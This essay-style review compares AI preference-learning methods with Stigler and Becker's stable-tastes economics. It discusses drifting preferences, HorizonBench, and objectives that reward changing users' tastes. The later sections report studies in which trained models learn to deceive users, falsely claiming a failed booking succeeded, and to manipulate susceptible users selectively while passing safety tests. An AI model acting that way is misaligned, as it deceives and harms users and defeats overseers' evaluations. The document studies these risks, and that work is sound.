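Like Stigler and Becker, Evans and colleagues treat people's tastes as fixed and look for other causes of their behaviour. But their learner can find only the causes that its designers thought of. If its list included beliefs and temptation but not jobs, it would have to explain the woman's switch to short answers by one of those two or treat it as noise. Stigler and Becker would also have disliked temptation as an explanation, since they ruled out even a steady preference for the present.

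A longer list of causes makes it harder to choose between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as that a person is trying to get as little as possible of what she wants. They suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, so that a habit, for example, may be a way to avoid the effort of planning. Stigler and Becker explained habit in much the same way in 1977.

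### Rewards that change over time

Other learners let the reward function change. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a static reward, and that dropping this assumption makes an already ambiguous problem worse, because the reward may then differ at every step. The complaint about endless degrees of freedom applies here too. To limit the ambiguity, the paper favours explanations in which the reward switches as few times as possible. For the woman with the chatbot, one switch between January and June would be enough. Adams and colleagues broke ties in a similar way for tobacco, but they minimised the size of the changes rather than their number.

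Son and colleagues instead give old comparisons less weight. Their version of the Bradley–Terry model allows scores to depend on the date and multiplies each comparison's weight by a factor γ for every period that has passed. Suppose γ is 0.8 a month and the developers train the model just after June. The June choices get full weight and the January choices about a third, so the model estimates that she picks detailed answers 35% of the time. If γ is 0.5, the January choices get only 3% of full weight, and the estimate falls to 22%, close to her actual 20%.

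Son and colleagues tested their method on data with simulated drift, created for instance by switching between two reward models that judged the answers differently. It did much better than methods that ignore time, and about as well when preferences had not changed. The simulations show that the method can handle drift, but they don't measure how much real people's preferences drift. Son and colleagues mention new information, social influence and changes in who answers the questions as possible causes, but their method discounts old choices in the same way whatever the cause. If the woman was only busy in June, the model discounts her January choices even though they will be useful again once she has more time.

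*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) tracks a changing reward by updating its estimate with a constant step size, where other methods shrink the step over time. The analysis assumes that the reward jumps at random, but the algorithm does not use that assumption or model why the reward changes.

A preference learner should discount old choices if people's tastes have changed, but not if people are just inconsistent, because then an old choice is as informative as a recent one. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions of 60 decisions within about two weeks, with some cases repeated. On average, participants changed their answer to the same case between 6% and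 20% of the time, and more often in the harder cases.

Some of this was probably more than noise. For the least stable participants, a model trained on one session mostly became less accurate over time, whereas pure noise should have made it equally inaccurate throughout. Other participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a learner should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it should probably trust the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell which from choices alone, even when they follow the same people over time.

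A learner can get round this by asking. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a written memory of each user's preferences. In the paper's example, Kate tells the agent on the first day that she likes Coke. On the second day she is sleepy, and when it brings her Coke, she says that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings her tea, but she now wants coffee. The paper treats the tea as a preference that depends on the situation and the coffee as a change in preference. Kate's behaviour doesn't establish this distinction, because the coffee could also depend on something about the third day, such as an early meeting. The agent would learn of it only if she mentioned it.

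They also proved that corrections are necessary. If a user's preferences switch three times and the agent updates its memory after its first mistake each time, it needs to make only about three mistakes, no matter how long she uses it. If it never uses her corrections, it keeps making mistakes at a steady rate. Asking questions beforehand doesn't solve this, because an agent that is sure she wants Coke has no reason to ask.

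### HorizonBench

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested in *HorizonBench* whether language models can infer unstated changes in a user's preferences from events in the user's life. They cite Stigler and Becker for one of two economic approaches to preference change. They note that recommender systems have used timestamped behaviour to model changing preferences since at least 2009, but in a conversation an event may imply a new preference before the user has acted on it.

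Li and colleagues simulated 360 users. They decided what each user preferred and which events changed those preferences before generating six months of conversation, so they knew the right answer to each of their 4,245 questions. One simulated user, a restaurant owner, likes stories and imagery when she needs support, but after several upheavals she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost, and the model has to pick the best of five replies. One of the replies tells her a story, which fits her earlier preference.

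The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which was possible because Li and colleagues had kept only questions that five models all got wrong without seeing the conversations. All 25 models did worse when the preference had changed, by 2.7 percentage points on average. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the reply that matched the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

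These differences are consistent but small. The models did almost as badly on preferences that had never changed, so the low scores mostly reflect how hard it was to identify the preference at all. A smaller test of two newer models, with 200 questions about changed preferences, is more informative. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. When Li and colleagues provided only the relevant conversations, the models did no better, at 27.0% and 58.0%. Adding one sentence that stated the new preference then raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The models therefore mainly had trouble inferring the preference from the event, rather than finding the event.

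In some cases, the event may not determine the new preference. Li and colleagues gave three people the old preference and the conversation about the event for 60 questions, and the majority picked the intended new preference in 52 of them. They also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks to see how often events change preferences. After 17.5% of the events that people planned and went through with, between two and five of six related ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. That figure includes any changes that would have happened without the event, which a comparison with people whose plans fell through might have shown.

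Stigler and Becker could explain many of these changes without any change in taste. Another simulated user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then wants direct advice. They could say that her time has become more valuable, so she gives up more by spending an hour on Socratic discussion. A model could reach the right answer by this reasoning or by supposing that the job had changed her taste for debate, and its score would be the same. Either way, it has to infer changed choices from changed circumstances, which the models find hard and which Stigler and Becker wanted economists to practise.

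### How far the likeness goes

Many preference learners can be said to assume fixed tastes because they use one fixed function and attribute all variation to its inputs or to noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that most methods for aligning AI with people's preferences treat those preferences as static. They think this is reasonable for short interactions but not for an assistant that serves someone for years. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism and adds that preferences form partly through the interaction itself.

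Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also discuss a partial remedy, which is for the learner to aim for what a person would want if she were better informed. A change in her choices then counts as a discovery about a preference she already had, as it did for the economist who found that she liked celeriac. This is very close to the stable-tastes assumption. They object that some changes leave a person no better informed than before, so there is no more reason to treat her later preferences as the true ones than her earlier ones. One of their examples, people who practise an art in order to appreciate it more, is weak because Stigler and Becker built their stable-tastes theory of music on that case. Their other example, adopting a new way of life, is much harder to describe as a gain in skill or knowledge.

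Franklin and colleagues want researchers to study directly how preferences change. In their framework, preferences depend on what people have done, what they are able to do, and the environment in which they choose. They say, for instance, that people tend to prefer activities they find easy. Stigler and Becker would attribute this to skill, not taste. On either account, the chatbot's designers would need to find out how much the woman knows about her subject, which a record of her choices doesn't contain. Franklin and colleagues proposed a research programme and did not build a preference learner that follows it.

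The main difference is that economists who adopt Stigler and Becker's assumption look for causes other than tastes to explain differences in behavior. A static reward model involves no such search, and its designers often assume fixed preferences only because their data leave them little choice. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which describes a reward model that adapts to individual users, lists static preferences among its limitations and says that existing datasets mostly record preferences at a single point in time.

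| Learner | Conclusion about the woman | Where the change goes | Does it follow the convention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static reward model | She is indifferent | An average, with the rest as noise | No, but it resembles it |
| Inverse reinforcement learning that includes her job | She wants detail when free and brevity when busy | The situation | Yes, if the designers looked for the cause |
| Evans and colleagues' learner | She wants what she always wanted | False beliefs or temptation | Yes, with a short list of causes |
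| Recommender based on her history | She will probably pick the short answer | An updated profile | No, but it resembles Becker's later theory |
| Son and colleagues' discounting | She now prefers short answers | A new reward | No |
| Liang and colleagues' agent | Whatever she reports | The situation or an updated profile | No |

It is less clear whether language models assume fixed tastes. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) criticise theories of rational choice for requiring the theorist to supply people's tastes from outside. They propose that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model does, to answer the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?" A chatbot that predicts a user's choices this way needs no separate reward function for her, so it has no such function to hold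 fixed. Its developers could still apply the stable-tastes convention by instructing it to check whether her time, knowledge or beliefs have changed before it records a new preference.

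## What the assumption hides when an AI system can change its user

The woman with the chatbot chose detailed answers in January and short ones by June. A change in her job, her knowledge or her tastes could explain the switch, but the chatbot could also have caused it. If it padded its long answers, she may have given up on them. If it complimented her on her quick questions, she may have come to see herself as someone who has no time for detail. Her choices look the same either way, and a learner with one fixed reward function treats them as evidence of what she wants.

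Assuming that a user's tastes are stable does little harm if the AI system only predicts her choices. But if the system also writes the answers, and its developers train it to please her, it can score higher either by giving her what she wants or by changing her tastes so that she is easier to please.

### Whose scores count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* builds such changes into the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the standard model, actions change the situation and one fixed reward function scores them. The 2024 model also gives the person a cognitive state, θ, which includes tastes, beliefs, mood and anything else that affects how they judge an outcome. The system's actions can change this too:

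(situation, θ, action) → (next situation, next θ)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function. A person in one state can also evaluate what the system would do to them in another state. For example, a sober man can object to anyone serving him whisky later tonight, even though he will be asking for it then.

In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him one makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. Bob scores each action like this:

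| Bob's state | Do nothing | Show a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The designers have to decide which Bob's scores to add up. They might score each step by the state he is in at the time:

total = R_θ₀(action 0) + R_θ₁(action 1) + R_θ₂(action 2) + …

Bob scores the first conspiracy theory at −100, because he is still his original self, and each later one at 100. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores 0 in total and doing nothing scores 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so it converts him. If Bob objected more strongly, the system would only have to plan further ahead before it converted him. Even if he scored the first conspiracy theory at −1,000, a system that planned 13 steps ahead would convert him, for a total of 200 against 130.

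The paper proves a more general result for settings where nothing happens by chance and the system can permanently move a person from one state to another. If the average score per step is higher after the move than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the move. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment.

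Planning only one or two steps ahead would protect Bob, but it would encourage other kinds of influence. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. The paper notes that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to reduce clickbait.

The designers could instead score every step by the preferences Bob has at the start. If he starts as his original self, the system never shows him a conspiracy theory. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers measure his preferences, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he ever recovered, it would try to convert him back. The paper calls this "reward lock-in". Measuring his preferences again may not help, because he would still be a conspiracy theorist and would ask for more.

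Scoring a system by the user's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that it will preserve them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then scores every step at −10.

Scoring by the final state is even worse for Bob, because a system that planned only one step ahead would convert him and score 100 instead of 10. The paper compares this with ordinary chatbot training, in which people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. It concedes that the comparison stretches the idea of preference change by treating reading a single answer as a change of state.

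### When both states would rather be left alone

Bob wants different things from the system in his two states. In another of the paper's examples, a man prefers inaction in both his original and altered states, but the system chooses to influence him anyway. In his original state, he scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In his altered state, he scores them at 25 and 20. Influence puts him in the altered state for the next step, and inaction returns him to the original one.

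Over three steps, doing nothing earns 5 each time, for a total of 15. Influencing him twice and then stopping earns 0, then 20, then 25, for a total of 45.

| Who scores all three steps | Do nothing | Influence twice, then stop |
|---|---|---|
| The man in his original state | 15 | 5 |
| The man in his altered state | 75 | 65 |
| Whichever state he is in at each step | 15 | 45 |

In either state, he would rather the system did nothing, by a margin of 10. The system influences him anyway because the altered state adds 20 to both scores. This extra 20 doesn't affect his ranking, so none of his choices could reveal it.

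A reward model trained only on his comparisons within each state could not detect the extra 20 either, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends on the difference between two scores, which is 5 in both states. A system trained on star ratings or viewing time might detect it. But if a man gives everything more stars after a month with the system, its designers may conclude that the system has improved, when it may only have made him rate more generously.

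The 20 points might, however, represent a real gain in well-being. A depressed man may dislike every therapy session, before and after he recovers, and still be glad to have recovered. The paper considers whether the system should shift people towards states with higher scores, and argues that it should respect a judgement the person holds in every state. This doesn't settle the question, because the man's scores in the example cover only what the system does, not how much he would like to be in one state rather than the other. The paper lists the lack of explicit preferences about influence among the limits of its model.

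### The altered state as capital

Economists who follow Stigler and Becker could avoid choosing between the two states by treating the cognitive state as another input to a fixed utility function, as Stigler and Becker did with consumption capital. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* discusses their paper but doesn't make this comparison, which is an inference from how the two models work.

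In the example where both states agree, each influencing action earns 5 points less than doing nothing but adds 20 points to the next step. Taking two of them raises the total from 15 points, the result of inaction, to 45. A concert works the same way in the 1977 model, because listening today makes later listening more rewarding. With a fixed utility function, the altered state therefore looks like productive capital, and a system that creates it looks like a good investor.

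Bob's conversion also looks like a good investment. The first conspiracy theory is worth 110 less to him than doing nothing, and each later one is worth 90 more than doing nothing was. In Stigler and Becker's terms, he has acquired a beneficial addiction and become skilled at enjoying conspiracy theories.

This accounting leaves out most of what the original Bob objected to. He gave −100 to every conspiracy theory, including those the system would show him after he had come to like them. The fixed function uses his score only for the first theory and the changed Bob's scores for the rest. The same substitution loses nothing for the music lover, because she never objected to becoming a better listener. She also chose to go to the concerts, whereas the system chooses for Bob, and its owners may profit from the result.

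A defender of stable tastes could reasonably reply that Bob always wanted accurate news and now wrongly believes that conspiracy theories provide it. An economist could then value the theories by what they really tell him and record a loss, as with false advertising. The paper agrees that a change in belief should not usually count as a change in the reward function, and suggests that designers could score actions by how the person would judge them with correct beliefs. Designers would have to separate Bob's false beliefs from any skill or taste he had acquired, and his clicks don't reveal which he has. The reply also fails when nobody is deceived. A system might gradually turn a man who loves long novels into one who prefers ten-second clips without telling him anything untrue.

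The paper also explains why including the cognitive state in the model doesn't settle whose judgement counts. If R(situation, θ, action) scores each step according to the person's state at that step, the designers have chosen the objective that converts Bob. Otherwise, they still have to say which state to use. The paper proves that they can turn any rule for judging a whole history into one fixed reward function by including the entire history in the situation and giving a single reward at the end. A fixed function is therefore always available, as it was for economists with one hidden price, but the designers can write it down only after deciding whose judgement to use.

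They can't make that decision from the scores alone. The paper also describes Diana, who has exactly the same scores as Bob. She is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she scores at −100 while tired and 100 once she has energy. Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana, but any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two alike.

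### Evidence that systems influence people

The examples show that some objectives reward influence, but not that real systems find ways to exert it or that such influence changes people's tastes.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied the question with simulated users. At each step, a recommender showed a user a list of items, the user picked one, and the user's preferences shifted according to Bernheim and his co-authors' theory of chosen preferences. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only the next choice did so less strongly. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

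Carroll and colleagues also measured how far each recommender moved users away from the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. On this measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a recommender penalised for such shifts. The researchers had programmed the simulated users' tastes to change, so the experiment shows that a recommender can exploit changeable tastes if people have them. The researchers noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

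Language models can learn to exploit users in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used 128,000 opening prompts in four settings: therapy, travel booking, advice on risky actions and political questions. The model had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well at first, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

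In the booking setting, the tool always failed and users could not see the error. They tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. Real users who believed the model would have formed a false belief, but their tastes would not have changed.

In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. This changed their behaviour and probably their beliefs. The researchers called the setting unrealistic because users who took the harmful action always enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

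The therapy and politics conversations lasted only one turn, so the users had no time to change. The model learned to exploit tastes and beliefs that users already had, by encouraging those who wanted to take drugs or steal and by agreeing with political opinions however extreme.

The most worrying result came from the therapy setting, where Williams and colleagues varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. They gave these users background descriptions that suggested gullibility or too much dependence on the chatbot, and described the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Developers who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but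 improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the model being trained to learn subtler manipulation.

Studies of real people on social media have found effects, though it is hard to say what changed in the people. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users that altered their feeds and changed the emotions they expressed. Their moods may have changed, or they may only have matched the tone of what they were reading. In another experiment, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. They also followed the news less, so their opinions may have changed because of the difference in what they read. Since they gave up the whole platform, including their friends' posts, the result doesn't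 isolate the effect of the recommendation algorithm.

An experiment could come closer to measuring tastes by randomly assigning people to one of two recommenders for three months and then giving everyone the same feed. If the two groups immediately made the same choices, the recommenders had changed only what people could choose from. If the groups still differed, the researchers could correct any false beliefs and test for skills that one group had gained, as with the winners of the concert lottery. A difference that remained after both steps would be fairly good evidence of a change in taste.

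### Judging by the preferences people would have had

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight objectives and finds that each either rewards influence that people may object to or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

One of them judges each action by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the system. With the original Bob, the system does nothing, since he would never have become a conspiracy theorist on his own. This objective also avoids lock-in. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system shows him one conspiracy theory and then stops, because without the system he would have recovered by the second step.

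Carroll and colleagues used a similar idea to penalise their recommender:

penalty = value of the chosen items to the person now − value of the same items under the preferences they would have had

If a man rates a clip at 8 but would have rated it at 3 without the recommender, the penalty is 5. The designers can't observe either number directly, so the researchers trained a model on past choices to estimate how preferences change. In the simulation, it predicted shifts almost as well as if it had known the true rule. The researchers had to assume how preferences lead to choices, and to hope that they could predict a new recommender's effects from people's histories with old ones.

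The meaning of "without the system" is also unclear. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as the baseline, but a random feed influences people too. Other researchers have used a chronological feed or no platform at all, and each baseline could give a different estimate of how much a recommender has changed someone.

The preferences people would have had without the system may also be bad for them. A man who is drinking more every month would want still more alcohol next month, and a system that judges by those preferences would help him get it. *Constructive Alignment* raises this objection for addiction, discrimination and violence, and argues that intervention in these cases may be needed to preserve a person's agency.

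### Acting only when every state approves

Another objective allows the system to act only if the person would score the result at least as highly as inaction in every cognitive state they could reach. Among the plans that pass, the designers choose one whose score can't be raised in one state without lowering it in another. This protects the man who wanted the system to leave him alone in both of his states, since influencing him twice lowers the total from 15 to 5 in one state and from 75 to 65 in the other. It also protects Bob, who in his original state would score three conspiracy theories at −300 and three steps of inaction at 30.

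Diana has the same scores as Bob, so the tired Diana can block the trainer forever. *Constructive Alignment* objects that, in practice, doing nothing would often be the best choice under this objective. People use tutors, therapists and trainers because they want to change, and a rule that prevents all contested influence would also prevent much of that change. A pupil who dreads becoming a poetry lover could veto lessons he would later be glad of.

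The system must also know every state it could put the person in, and how the person would score its actions in each. The requirement becomes harder to meet as the system becomes more persuasive, because the person would have to approve of an action in every state the system could produce, including those it never would. If a chatbot could turn Diana into a religious ascetic who rejects exercise as vanity, it could give her a fitness plan only if she would also approve of the plan as that ascetic.

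### Capping how much people change

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will influence people and proposes limits on how much. One limit applies at every moment to the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and under some baseline, and another applies to the sum of these distances over time:

distance at each step ≤ δ_max

sum of the distances ≤ B

Suppose a man's interest in music would stay at 5 out of 10 without the system. If the system raises it to 6 in January and it stays there all year, the monthly distances add up to 12. If the system instead raises it to 10 for two months and then lets it return to 5, the total is 10. Under the overall limit, a small, lasting gain therefore counts as more influence than a brief obsession. A monthly limit of 2 would block the obsession. The paper presents the monthly limit as a way to control the speed of change,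 but as written it controls only the distance, so the system could still raise his interest from 5 to 7 in a single month.

The formula also compares expected preferences, which can hide large changes. If the system tossed a coin and pushed the man's interest to either 0 or 10, his expected interest would still be 5 and the formula would record no influence. Averaging over users would similarly hide large changes in a few people. If a chatbot moved a susceptible 2% of users by 5 points, the average would move by only 0.1.

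Designers can choose the baseline to allow some wanted change. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing an educational system with a human tutor. If a pupil came to love poetry as quickly as they might with a good teacher, that change would not count toward the limit. To use this baseline, the designers would have to know how a human tutor changes pupils' preferences.

The cap treats an improvement and a corruption of the same size alike, so the paper adds other constraints. One requires that the system not make people's beliefs less accurate, on average, where those beliefs affect their preferences. This would forbid the lie about the booking but allow the gradual shift from novels to clips. Another requires that the person not regret the outcome at the end. By itself, this constraint would let a system pass by making the person content with whatever it had done. The paper tracks beliefs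 and preferences separately, but it acknowledges that the system can observe neither and must infer both from what people do and say.

### A shared rule for how people change

Designers can't observe how one person would have developed under two different systems, so any forecast of change has to draw on other people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proposes using data from many people to learn how people change. It assumes that different people can be in the same cognitive state and that the same rule governs how everyone moves between states.

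This is close to Becker's extended utility function of 1996, in which people share one function and differ only in their past experience and company. Designers who stop assuming that tastes are fixed may therefore still need to assume a fixed rule for how tastes change. If music lessons made one pupil love Bach and another dislike him, the designers would have to suppose that the pupils started in different states, or that chance made the difference. That would let them explain almost any result, which is what Stigler and Becker complained about.

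Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate, rather than with anyone's preferences. Parents who hire a poetry tutor expect the tutor to change what their child enjoys, but nobody expects a flight-booking assistant to change a traveller's tastes. A standard for the booking assistant could forbid it to lie about a booking, and nobody would need to predict the traveller's tastes to write that rule. A standard is harder to write for a general-purpose assistant that someone uses every day for years. People who agree that it should be honest may still disagree about whether it should nudge Diana off the sofa.
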